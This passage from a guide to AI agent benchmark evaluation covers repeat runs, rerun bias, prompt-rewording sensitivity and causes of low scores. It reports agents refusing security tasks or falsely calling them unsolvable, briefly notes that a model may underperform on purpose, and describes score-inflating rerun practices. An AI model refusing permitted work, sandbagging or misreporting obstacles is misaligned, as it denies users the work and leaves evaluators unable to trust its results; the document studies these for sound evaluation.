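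The usual correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where *m* is the number of tasks per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. In Qiu's data, $\rho$ was about 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. Even with that low correlation, drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Evaluators need this correction for general claims, but not for checking whether the same 100 tasks would give the same score again.

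### Calculating the number of runs

To compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks, an evaluator can calculate the number of runs in advance. If each agent gets *n* runs and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives

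$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so nine runs of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to work out the number of runs for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their SWE-bench Verified experiment:

| True difference | $\sigma$ = 0.7 | $\sigma$ = 1.5 | $\sigma$ = 1.8 |
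|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for their 12 configurations and found a significant departure from a bell curve in only one, though they acknowledge that the test is weak with ten runs per configuration.

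When one agent is compared with a fixed number, such as the edge of an expected range, only the agent's score varies, so the formula drops the 2. The new model's first score was 15 points below the range. With a standard deviation of 3.3, the formula gives 0.4 runs, so one fresh run is enough. Four runs are still worthwhile because they show how large the gap is and whether scores vary more than expected from run to run. By contrast, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on this benchmark would take 44 runs of each.

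These counts apply only to claims about the benchmark's own tasks. Claims that extend beyond those tasks also require enough tasks, and Miller's version of the formula gives that number. Under plausible assumptions about how much two models' strengths differ, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 tasks, even with no variation between runs. By the same calculation, a 500-task benchmark can't reliably detect a general difference smaller than about 4 points, however many times the evaluator runs it.

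### Comparing agents task by task

An evaluator can make a general comparison more precise without any extra runs by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task. Some tasks are hard for almost every agent, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. The variance of the difference between agents A and B becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)+\frac{\overline{p_A(1-p_A)}}{n_A}+\frac{\overline{p_B(1-p_B)}}{n_B}\right].$$

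If the agents find the same tasks hard, the first term is small.

In the invented example, model 3 scored 46 on benchmark B, and the new model scored 31 in the first of its four fresh runs. If the evaluator has only the two totals, the 15-point difference has a standard error of 6.8 points. If task-level results show that both models solved 23 tasks, model 3 alone solved 23, and the new model alone solved 8, the standard error falls to 5.4 points. Four runs of each model would reduce it to about 3.5 points, if model 3 is as inconsistent as the new one.

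In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeated answers. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing removes the variation caused by problem difficulty that the models share. Most of the remaining variation comes from luck in individual attempts, which averaging reduces.

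Pairing works only if both agents faced the same task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes abandoning a paired comparison because one version of the agent received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, although the task names matched. Task-level results can also help find the cause of a surprising score. If most of the 23 tasks that only model 3 solved need the same tool, the evaluator should check whether the new model could use it.

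### Why the first run doesn't count

The average of 34.5 leaves out the original score of 31. Including it would lower the average only to 33.8, but it would also introduce a bias, because that low score was the evaluator's reason for rerunning the test. Unusually low scores are more likely than others to include bad luck, so fresh runs tend to come out higher even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

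The share of a surprise that is likely to disappear in repeat runs depends on the benchmark. If prediction errors and luck both follow bell curves, the expected share is the run-to-run variance divided by the total variance of the gaps between predicted and actual scores. An 80% range of 34 to 66 implies that those gaps have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.3 points, luck accounts for about 7% of a typical gap, or 1.3 of the 19 points between the prediction of 50 and the score of 31. On a 30-task benchmark with the same 80% range but a run-to-run standard deviation of 9 points, luck would account for about half of the gap.

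Jarmak gives an example of a lead that almost disappeared in repeat runs. In one run of five coding tasks, one version of an agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. Jarmak then ran both versions three more times. The overall lead fell to 0.0035, which was not significant, and the two versions tied on the task that had produced most of the original lead. Including the original run in the average would have kept part of a lead that was due to chance.

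Leaving out the first run loses little precision, since using five runs instead of four would only reduce the standard error from 1.7 to 1.5 points. The evaluator should still publish the original score so that readers can see what prompted the extra runs.

### Rerunning only the disappointing scores

A developer who expects a score of 50 and gets 31 may run the test again and report whichever score is higher. For two runs of the same agent, the higher score exceeds the agent's true mean by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56 standard deviations. On the invented benchmark, this is 1.9 points.

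| What the evaluator does | Average error in the reported score |
|---|---|
| Reports the first run | 0 |
| Reruns if the first score is below the agent's true average, and keeps the higher score | +1.6 |
| Always runs twice and keeps the higher score | +1.9 |
| Runs five times and keeps the highest score | +3.9 |
| Reruns every failed task once and counts a success in either attempt | +11 |

A developer who expects unrealistically high scores will rerun nearly every test, so the full 1.9 points apply. On a test of dangerous abilities, the reported score can instead be too low if the developer reruns the test after an alarming score and keeps the lower result.

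Rerunning only the failed tasks inflates the score by far the most, because it turns pass@1 into pass@2. The increase equals the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 11 points here. An evaluator can easily do this by accident by blaming failures on the infrastructure and trying again. Rerunning an attempt because the server crashed is legitimate, as long as the evaluator identifies crashes from the logs and reruns every affected attempt, including any that passed.

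Evaluators should write down the rerun rule before the first run. For example, the rule could require four fresh runs whenever a score falls outside the expected range, whether too high or too low, with the average of those four as the reported score. The rule should also specify which errors justify repeating an attempt. It must not allow evaluators to stop as soon as the average looks right, since that is another way of choosing a favourable result. Jarmak adds that evaluators should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, so that the observed difference can't influence the threshold.

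### Is it worth the cost?

Repeat runs take a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 runs they hosted themselves, or roughly 44 GPU-hours per run. Confirming a 1-point difference, with 36 runs of each of two agents, would take over 3,000 GPU-hours. They acknowledge that this is a problem for academic groups like theirs, but argue that making bad decisions based on noise is worse in the long run.

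That argument is more convincing for a company choosing a model than for a small group that can't pay. But checking a surprising score is one of the cheapest uses of repeat runs, because large differences take few runs to confirm. If a score is 15 points below the expected range and one fresh run gives a similar result, the evaluator can stop considering luck and spend the remaining money on reading transcripts. Confirming a difference of 1 or 2 points may not be worth the cost, and the evaluator can instead report that the test could not distinguish the two agents.

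When money is limited, it is better to run every task once than half of the tasks twice. One fresh run of all 100 tasks estimates the new model's benchmark average with a standard error of 3.3 points. Two runs of a random 50 tasks cost the same but have a standard error of 4.8 points, because the selected half may be easier or harder than the rest. Running more tasks fewer times is also better for general claims. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 attempts, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten, when differences between tasks are large compared with the agent's inconsistency.

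If the claim is about agent work in general, adding benchmarks helps more than adding runs. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

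## Does the score hold when the prompt is reworded?

Repeat runs all use the same prompt, so an evaluator has to reword it to find out whether its wording suits a model unusually well or badly. In tests of agents and of the small decisions that agents make, rewording has moved scores by anywhere from a fraction of a point to 36 points.

### Format, paraphrase and added help

Evaluators can change a prompt's format, wording or content. Format covers spacing, punctuation, labels and the order of items. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where relabelling the answer options from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models. A paraphrase changes only the wording, while a content change adds something, such as a hint, a checklist or a reminder of what matters.

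Format changes and paraphrases test robustness, because a person who can do the task would do equally well with either version. Adding help to the prompt changes the task. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), a test of agents on mobile app development, compared a baseline prompt with 11 others that used strategies such as defensive programming or a structured checklist. The agent completed between 4% and 10% of the tasks, and no strategy beat the baseline's 10%. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the best and worst prompts differed by only three tasks. Even if one strategy had clearly won, the result would have shown only which advice helps, not whether the score holds when the same task is reworded.

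Adding pressure to a prompt also changes the task, so it would be wrong to count the resulting change in score as sensitivity to wording. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models business decisions in which one option meets the company's goal but harms people. Adding a nudge that stressed the importance of the goal lowered some models' safety scores by double figures.

### How agents respond to rewording

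*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of agents. It covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of every task. The default style imitates hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so it changes the format as well as the wording. On tau-bench, the simulated customer kept to the same style in its later messages.

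Their measure of prompt robustness is a ratio:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded prompts}}{\text{accuracy with original prompts}},\ 1\right).$$

A value of 1 means the agent lost none of its successes, and 0.9 means it lost a tenth of them. On tau-bench, most of the leading models lost very little, but on GAIA the same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models. The loss varied a lot between models, and the newest ones generally did slightly better. Most models still performed well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random or renamed the tools' parameters, so the models differed more in how well they handled rewording than in how well they handled these technical changes.

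Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom the agent has. A customer-service request leads to a narrow set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, but an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further with each step. The difference could also come from the graders. The tau-bench grader checks the final state of a database, while GAIA's compares the agent's answer with a stored one and allows only some differences in formatting. If the agent replies casually to a casually worded question, GAIA's grader may reject a correct answer. Transcripts of the failed attempts would show which explanation is right.

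One of the sample rewordings also changes the task. The original prompt asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded prompt mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

Other studies of agents are smaller or less direct. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two agent designs on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling returns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 attempts) with the original requests to 88.1% (141 of 160) with altered ones. The altered requests included paraphrases, but also irrelevant details and corrections partway through, which make the task harder for anyone. Half of the attempts in each condition also included simulated tool failures. The result shows that agents succeeded less often with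 messy requests, but not how much of the drop came from wording.

Simhi and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the stated goal in their scenarios, then retested four models. Each model gets one score for avoiding harm to people and another for accepting harm to objects. Seven of the eight scores moved by about a point or less, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding harm to people rose by about 5 points. With 1,428 scenarios, the run-to-run standard deviation can't exceed 1.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. However, the models only chose between two options, with no tools and no further steps in which a small misreading could lead to larger errors.

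*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) reports the largest change. The study tested whether small models could take over routine decisions inside an agent, such as which tool to call, using each original prompt and three neutral paraphrases. Llama-3.2-1B chose the correct tool in 91.3% of cases with one paraphrase and 55.1% with another, and its score with the original prompt was in between. The other six models' scores on this task varied by 1 to 6 points. On a test of whether to approve shell commands, Qwen3-0.6B approved 1.2% of the dangerous ones with the original wording and all of them with two of the paraphrases. Hu and Ramachandran point out that this model could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones, so rewording switched it from refusing nearly everything to approving everything. These results show that a neutral rewording can change a score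 greatly. However, both models are very small by current standards and each decision is a single step, so the results are a poor guide to how rewording affects a leading model in a full agent loop.

Wording may matter more when the instructions leave the agent free to choose what to do. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents worked in simulated public services with prompts that gave them freedom or no goal. A Llama model produced work in 53% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% to 100% with two paraphrases. Each paraphrase had only ten runs, so eight successes could still be luck, but ten would be very unlikely if the true rate were 53%. One model also probed the limits of its environment less often, falling from about three turns per run to almost none. These figures describe behaviour rather than success, but an agent that often produces nothing will also score badly.

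### Why a capped ratio can mislead

Rabanser and colleagues' ratio can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show when rewording raises a score. An agent that scores 35 with the original prompt and 50 with paraphrases gets a robustness of 1, the same as an agent that scores 35 both times. The cap makes sense for someone who wants to know how much a deployed agent's performance might drop. But when a score is surprisingly low, a rewording that raises it is the most informative result an evaluator can get, because it shows that the agent can do more than the original score suggested.

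The cap also distorts averages. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the 26 tau-bench tasks regardless of wording, and its results vary between attempts as much as in the invented example. With five attempts per task in each condition, chance would typically move the uncapped ratio up or down by about 0.07. The cap removes the upward movements but keeps the downward ones, so the capped ratio averages about 0.97. A robustness of 0.97 on a benchmark this small is therefore no evidence that the agent is sensitive to wording. An evaluator checking a surprising score should report the two accuracies, or at least the uncapped ratio.

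### The dispute over question-answering tests

Far more research on prompt wording uses question-answering tests, in which the model answers once and uses no tools, than agent benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting had large effects in older models. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains and how much of it was ever caused by the models themselves.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied many small changes to standard benchmarks. The table gives the drop in score, in percent, from the original prompt to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

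| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, including those of the leading models. Paraphrases barely lowered scores except for GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. They suggest that paraphrasing may have had little effect because the language model that wrote the paraphrases standardised the questions and made them easier.

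Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They split the variance into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question, much as Miller separates task difficulty from luck. But they ran each version only once, so the differences between versions include run-to-run variation. They acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound.

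*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, with 34 models and about 265,000 paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. If all the models lose a similar amount, it is still reasonable to compare them using the same wording. The absolute scores are less informative, and part of the drop could come from models having seen the original questions in training.

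*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school maths problems with the original wording. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly in every version, and 99.2% in at least one. No single prompt would produce the 38.2% score, because the failures on different problems come from different rewordings. Like pass^k, this worst-case score falls as the number of versions grows. For example, a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right will get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

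Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. Different models tended to fail on the same types of rewording, which is evidence that more than chance is involved. But the supposedly harmless changes include "content removal" and "added ambiguity". They used a language model to check that the answers stayed the same, but did not compare its results with human checks.

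Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how the answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored most of the answers both traditionally and with a language model as judge. Traditional scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options in multiple-choice questions, and matches an extracted answer against a stored one in open questions. Across the templates, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 28 points with traditional scoring to half a point with the judge. For the four open models, the average correlation between the model rankings that different templates produced rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

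A well-built rigid grader can be stable. On MATH, where the scoring code recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, traditional scoring was about as steady as the judge. The judge's verdicts also closely matched those of human annotators. But some sensitivity is real. According to the human verdicts, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions checked. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%.

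### Is it the wording or just luck?

Most of these experiments don't rule out chance as the reason a score changes when the prompt is reworded. Rewording gives the model different text to continue, so it changes the random variation in the answers, just as a new seed does. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this. A model that is almost undecided between two answers then gives nearly the same one in every run, but a small change to the prompt can switch it to the other, which makes the effect of rewording look larger than it is.

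To separate the effect of rewording from random variation, researchers have to repeat each wording with normal sampling. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). They tested four models on about 400 questions, writing each question in seven ways and sampling five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time across repeats and 17.2% of the time across wordings. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer,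 and likewise found that the variation over three runs was small compared with the drop from original to reworded questions.

So wording affects results beyond luck, at least in these mostly small models. How much it affects a benchmark score depends on what the evaluator rewords. Faghih and colleagues reworded each question separately, so a helpful rewording of one question tends to cancel a harmful rewording of another. Their disagreement rates for Qwen3-8B imply a standard deviation of 1.8 points in its score on the 102 TruthfulQA questions over repeat runs with fixed wordings, and 2.9 points if each run used a randomly chosen wording of every question. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions that all the questions share, so the effects don't cancel because a bad phrase affects every question at once.

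Agents get long instructions that are shared across tasks, so an awkward phrase there could lower the score a lot. But agents may also be less sensitive to wording than a model that must answer in one go, because an agent that misreads a request can discover the mistake from an error message and try again. The argument about rigid graders also applies to agent benchmarks that grade by comparing strings, such as GAIA. It applies less to graders that run code or inspect a database, although the agent still has to put its work in the right place. The multiple-choice results about option labels and answer probabilities have no obvious counterpart in agent benchmarks.

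### Testing wordings and runs together

An evaluator can check a surprising agent score by paraphrasing the prompt several ways, running each version several times, and comparing how much the score varies between wordings with how much it varies between runs of the same wording. It is best to start with the shared instructions, because rewriting them takes minutes and affects every task. If another language model plays a customer or grades the work, its prompt should be tested the same way. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), reordering or shortening the prompts of the interviewer and the judge in a simulated consulting interview changed the overall score by at most 0.12 points, or 1.45%.

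Before running the reworded prompts, the evaluator has to check that they mean the same as the original. Thakur and colleagues ask whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". Faghih and colleagues used language models as judges. People reviewed 1,072 of the pairs and agreed with the models' verdicts on about 97% to 98% of them.

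A paraphrase of an agent task has to keep the same final answer and every file name, limit, permitted tool and instruction about where to put the result. The evaluator can list these details for both versions and check whether the paraphrase added or dropped any. The rewording that names Paris would fail this check. Having a person write some of the paraphrases also helps, because Romanou and colleagues suspect that model-written ones are unusually easy to follow.

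With *n* runs of each wording, the evaluator can estimate how much the wording itself contributes:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the wordings' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. Even if all wordings were equally good, their averages would differ a little by chance, and the last term subtracts the variance expected from this. If the result is zero or negative, the data show no effect of wording.

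### Four wordings of the invented benchmark

In the invented example, the new model averaged 34.5 over four fresh runs on benchmark B. The evaluator writes three paraphrases of the shared instructions and runs the benchmark four times with each.

| Instruction | Four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete the task below and give your final answer." (original) | 31, 38, 33, 36 | 34.5 |
| "Carry out the following task, then give your final answer." | 35, 30, 31, 36 | 33 |
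| "Here is a task. Do it and give your final answer." | 39, 33, 37, 35 | 36 |
| "Complete the task below and submit your final answer." | 48, 55, 50, 51 | 51 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If all four wordings were equally good, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 3.4 points, and by more than 6 points only 5% of the time. The averages for the three versions with "give" differ by at most 3 points, and their variance is 2.25, less than the 2.7 expected from chance alone, so they show no effect of wording.

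The version with "submit" scores 15 points more than the next best, which is far too much for luck. It differs from the original by one word, and most people would read the two as the same request. The four runs of the original prompt ruled out bad luck as the cause of the low score, but they couldn't show that the model was able to score 51. Rabanser and colleagues' ratio wouldn't show it either. The three paraphrases average 40, above 34.5, so the agent would get a perfect 1.

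Three of the four wordings give similar average scores and one differs, so the evaluator should publish the average for each wording. The standard deviation over all four, about 8 points by the formula, would on its own suggest that every small rewording changes the score. The next step is to find out from the transcripts why changing a single verb affects the score so much.

This design took 12 additional runs, but the evaluator could have found the same effect with seven by running each paraphrase once, then confirming the result with four new runs of the "submit" version. The first run of that version would probably have scored within a few points of 51, still far from the others. Running each paraphrase only once would, however, miss a wording that shifts the score by just 3 or 4 points.

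### Why the best wording isn't the score

Reporting 51, the highest of several results, would introduce the same bias as keeping the better of two runs. It would also make the surprise seem to disappear, because the regression on older models predicted about 50. If four wordings are equally good and each has four runs, the highest average will exceed the true score by about 1.7 points. With 20 wordings and one run of each, the excess will be about 6 points. Scoring the chosen wording on fresh runs removes this bias.

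Even unlimited runs would leave a second problem. The older models' scores, and the expected range based on them, come from the original wording, with no search for a better one. Hu and Ramachandran make this argument about their own results, saying that picking a favourable wording afterwards would measure their search for prompts rather than the model. They add that a score which collapses under a neutral rewording does not show an ability anyone could rely on.

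The evaluator should therefore run at least one older model with "submit" as well. Model 3 scored 46 with the original prompt. If it rises to about 62, the new wording helps both models by a similar amount, and the new model is still as far behind. If model 3 stays at 46, the original wording lowered only the new model's score, and 34.5 was misleading as a comparison of the two models' abilities. Until that run is done, a fair report would give 34.5 as the score with the benchmark's own prompt and 51 as the score with a named alternative.

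### Should a comparison use the average or the best?

Using the same prompt for every model can favour some of them. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on analysing computer security logs and found that the same change of prompt could improve one model's results and worsen another's on the same task and data. They warn against using their benchmark for head-to-head comparisons without first exploring choices such as the prompt.

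An average over wordings is useful for measuring performance in ordinary use, where people phrase the same request differently. Every model should be tested on the same wordings, and these should resemble what people write. In the invented example, the average over the four wordings is 38.6, which is not close to the score for any single wording. The average also depends on which wordings the evaluator chose, and it would have been higher with two versions containing "submit" instead of one.

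Testing each model with its best wording shows what it can do when prompted well. This matters to a company that will tune one prompt and use it for a year, and to anyone testing for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can also try many prompts. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator should try the same number of wordings for each model, use some of the tasks to choose the best one, and report its score on the rest.

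Models with similar average success rates can suit different uses. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success over all wordings differed by no more than 2 points. In about half of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed with at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed with all five. On a test of tool calls, GPT-5.4 mini led Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points when all five had to succeed and trailed it by 6.8 points when one success was enough. Success with all five wordings matters for an agent that acts on requests without supervision, and success with at least one matters for a user who can rephrase and try again.

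## Why might a score stay too low after repeat runs?

A score that stays low over many runs may mean that the agent can't do the tasks. It may also mean that something in the test blocks the agent or rejects its work in every run.

Failing a task in every attempt is normal, even on a sound benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR makes six attempts at each task, so six failures are an ordinary result, but a broken grader would also produce six failures.

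A fault can even make a score vary less between runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, so its score averages 50 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.0 points. If a missing file makes 40 of the tasks impossible, the average falls to 30. The standard deviation also falls, to 3.9, because the agent fails those 40 tasks on every run.

### What each cause looks like in a transcript

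The common causes of a low score usually leave different signs in the transcripts.

| Cause | Sign in the transcript | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or package | Tool outputs such as "command not found" or "permission denied" | Install what is missing and rerun |
| Exhausted limit | The record stops in the middle of useful work | Raise the limit and rerun |
| Refusal | The agent apologises, calls a step too dangerous or stops using its tools | Rerun the refused attempts with another prompt |
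| Flawed task | The agent follows its instructions, but the stored answer requires something else | Have a person solve the task from the instructions alone |
| Strict or broken grader | The finished work is right, but the grade is a fail | Grade the saved work by hand |
| Attempt never graded | The agent finishes, but no grading step follows | Run the grader on the saved work |

A model may also underperform on purpose, and its transcripts may then look like those of a model that lacks the ability.

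Missing tools are the easiest cause to find, because a simple text search picks up their standard error messages. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and a cybersecurity test in which installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. But agents often work around an error and succeed, so the evaluator should check how often it appears in passed attempts as well as failed ones. If it appears in 40% of both, it probably explains little of the low score.

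Runs that hit a resource limit are harder to judge, because more resources may always help. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the token count, up to 50 million tokens. On such tasks, no single limit gives the "true" score, so the evaluator can only report the limit alongside the result.

### Refusals

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated an unexpectedly low score and discovered refusals. They ran an agent ten times on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Each of the 400 attempts had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on time, steps or wrong guesses. When they read some low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped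 halfway through.

They first searched for more refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few but missed those worded differently. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). When they compared the model's labels with a researcher's, 99.0% matched.

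During this comparison, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the environment was broken. They added giving up on a supposedly unsolvable task to their definition of an indirect refusal. Counting such an attempt as a refusal is risky when the evaluator already suspects a fault, because the agent may be right. Someone should check the agent's claim first.

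The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found refusals on a larger scale in 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, each of which attempted 71 security tasks ten times. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In a table of results, B4 would have looked like an agent that kept guessing wrong. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

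Three other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, these three said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages. The scaffold required a tool call in every turn, but UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns. It is hard to know whether giving up caused these failures or followed from them, since an agent that has run out of ideas will also stop calling tools. UK AISI acknowledges that its data don't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would solve.

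An evaluator can calculate how much refusals might be lowering a score. Suppose an agent passes 31% of all attempts and refuses another 30%. It passes 44% (31/70) of the attempts it doesn't refuse. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 31%, if it failed every attempt it had refused, to 61%, if it passed them all. Whether 31% is too low depends on the purpose of the test. It is a fair forecast for a customer, who will meet the same refusals. On a test of dangerous abilities, it may be far too low, because an attacker will look for a way around the refusals.

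### Tasks and graders that reject good work

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in tau-bench Airline, where the agent has to follow a written company policy. In nine tasks, the stored answer broke that policy, for example by cancelling a ticket without a valid reason. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as one saying that the customer does not want to "waste" a certificate. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

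Across 13 agents, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 flawed tasks was therefore only 1.6%, so almost no agent could pass them reliably.

Removing tasks that agents fail will raise a score even if nothing is wrong with the tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time. The best evidence that the 25 tasks are flawed is that a team at Amazon checked the benchmark separately and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Language models were less reliable at finding flawed tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound after checking by hand. The models were also told to look only at failed attempts, so they could find stored answers that caused good work to fail but not those that let bad work pass. The corrected score may therefore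 be somewhat too high.

Flaws like these lower some models' scores more than others. If the stored answer violates the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails, while one that gives in to the customer may pass. A new model that is more careful can therefore score below its predecessors.

Grading errors can also lower strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team behind the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. Correcting errors in the grading and the tasks then raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

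Some of the errors came from the way the grader allowed for small numerical differences. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula gives

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 4.97\,s.$$

When all three runs gave exactly the same number, *s* was zero and the interval had no width, so an answer that differed only in its last decimal place counted as wrong. Other tasks were worded loosely, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the whole 17-point difference to the strict intervals, but the team also cites the loose wording and the lost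 dataset.

The corrections reduced the agent's failure rate from 22% to 5%, so errors in the benchmark caused about three quarters of its apparent failures. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and the same errors were much harder to notice. A grader that rejects correct answers barely lowers a weak agent's score, because the agent rarely produces them. A strong new model can therefore score below its expected range because of an error that had almost no effect on older models' scores.

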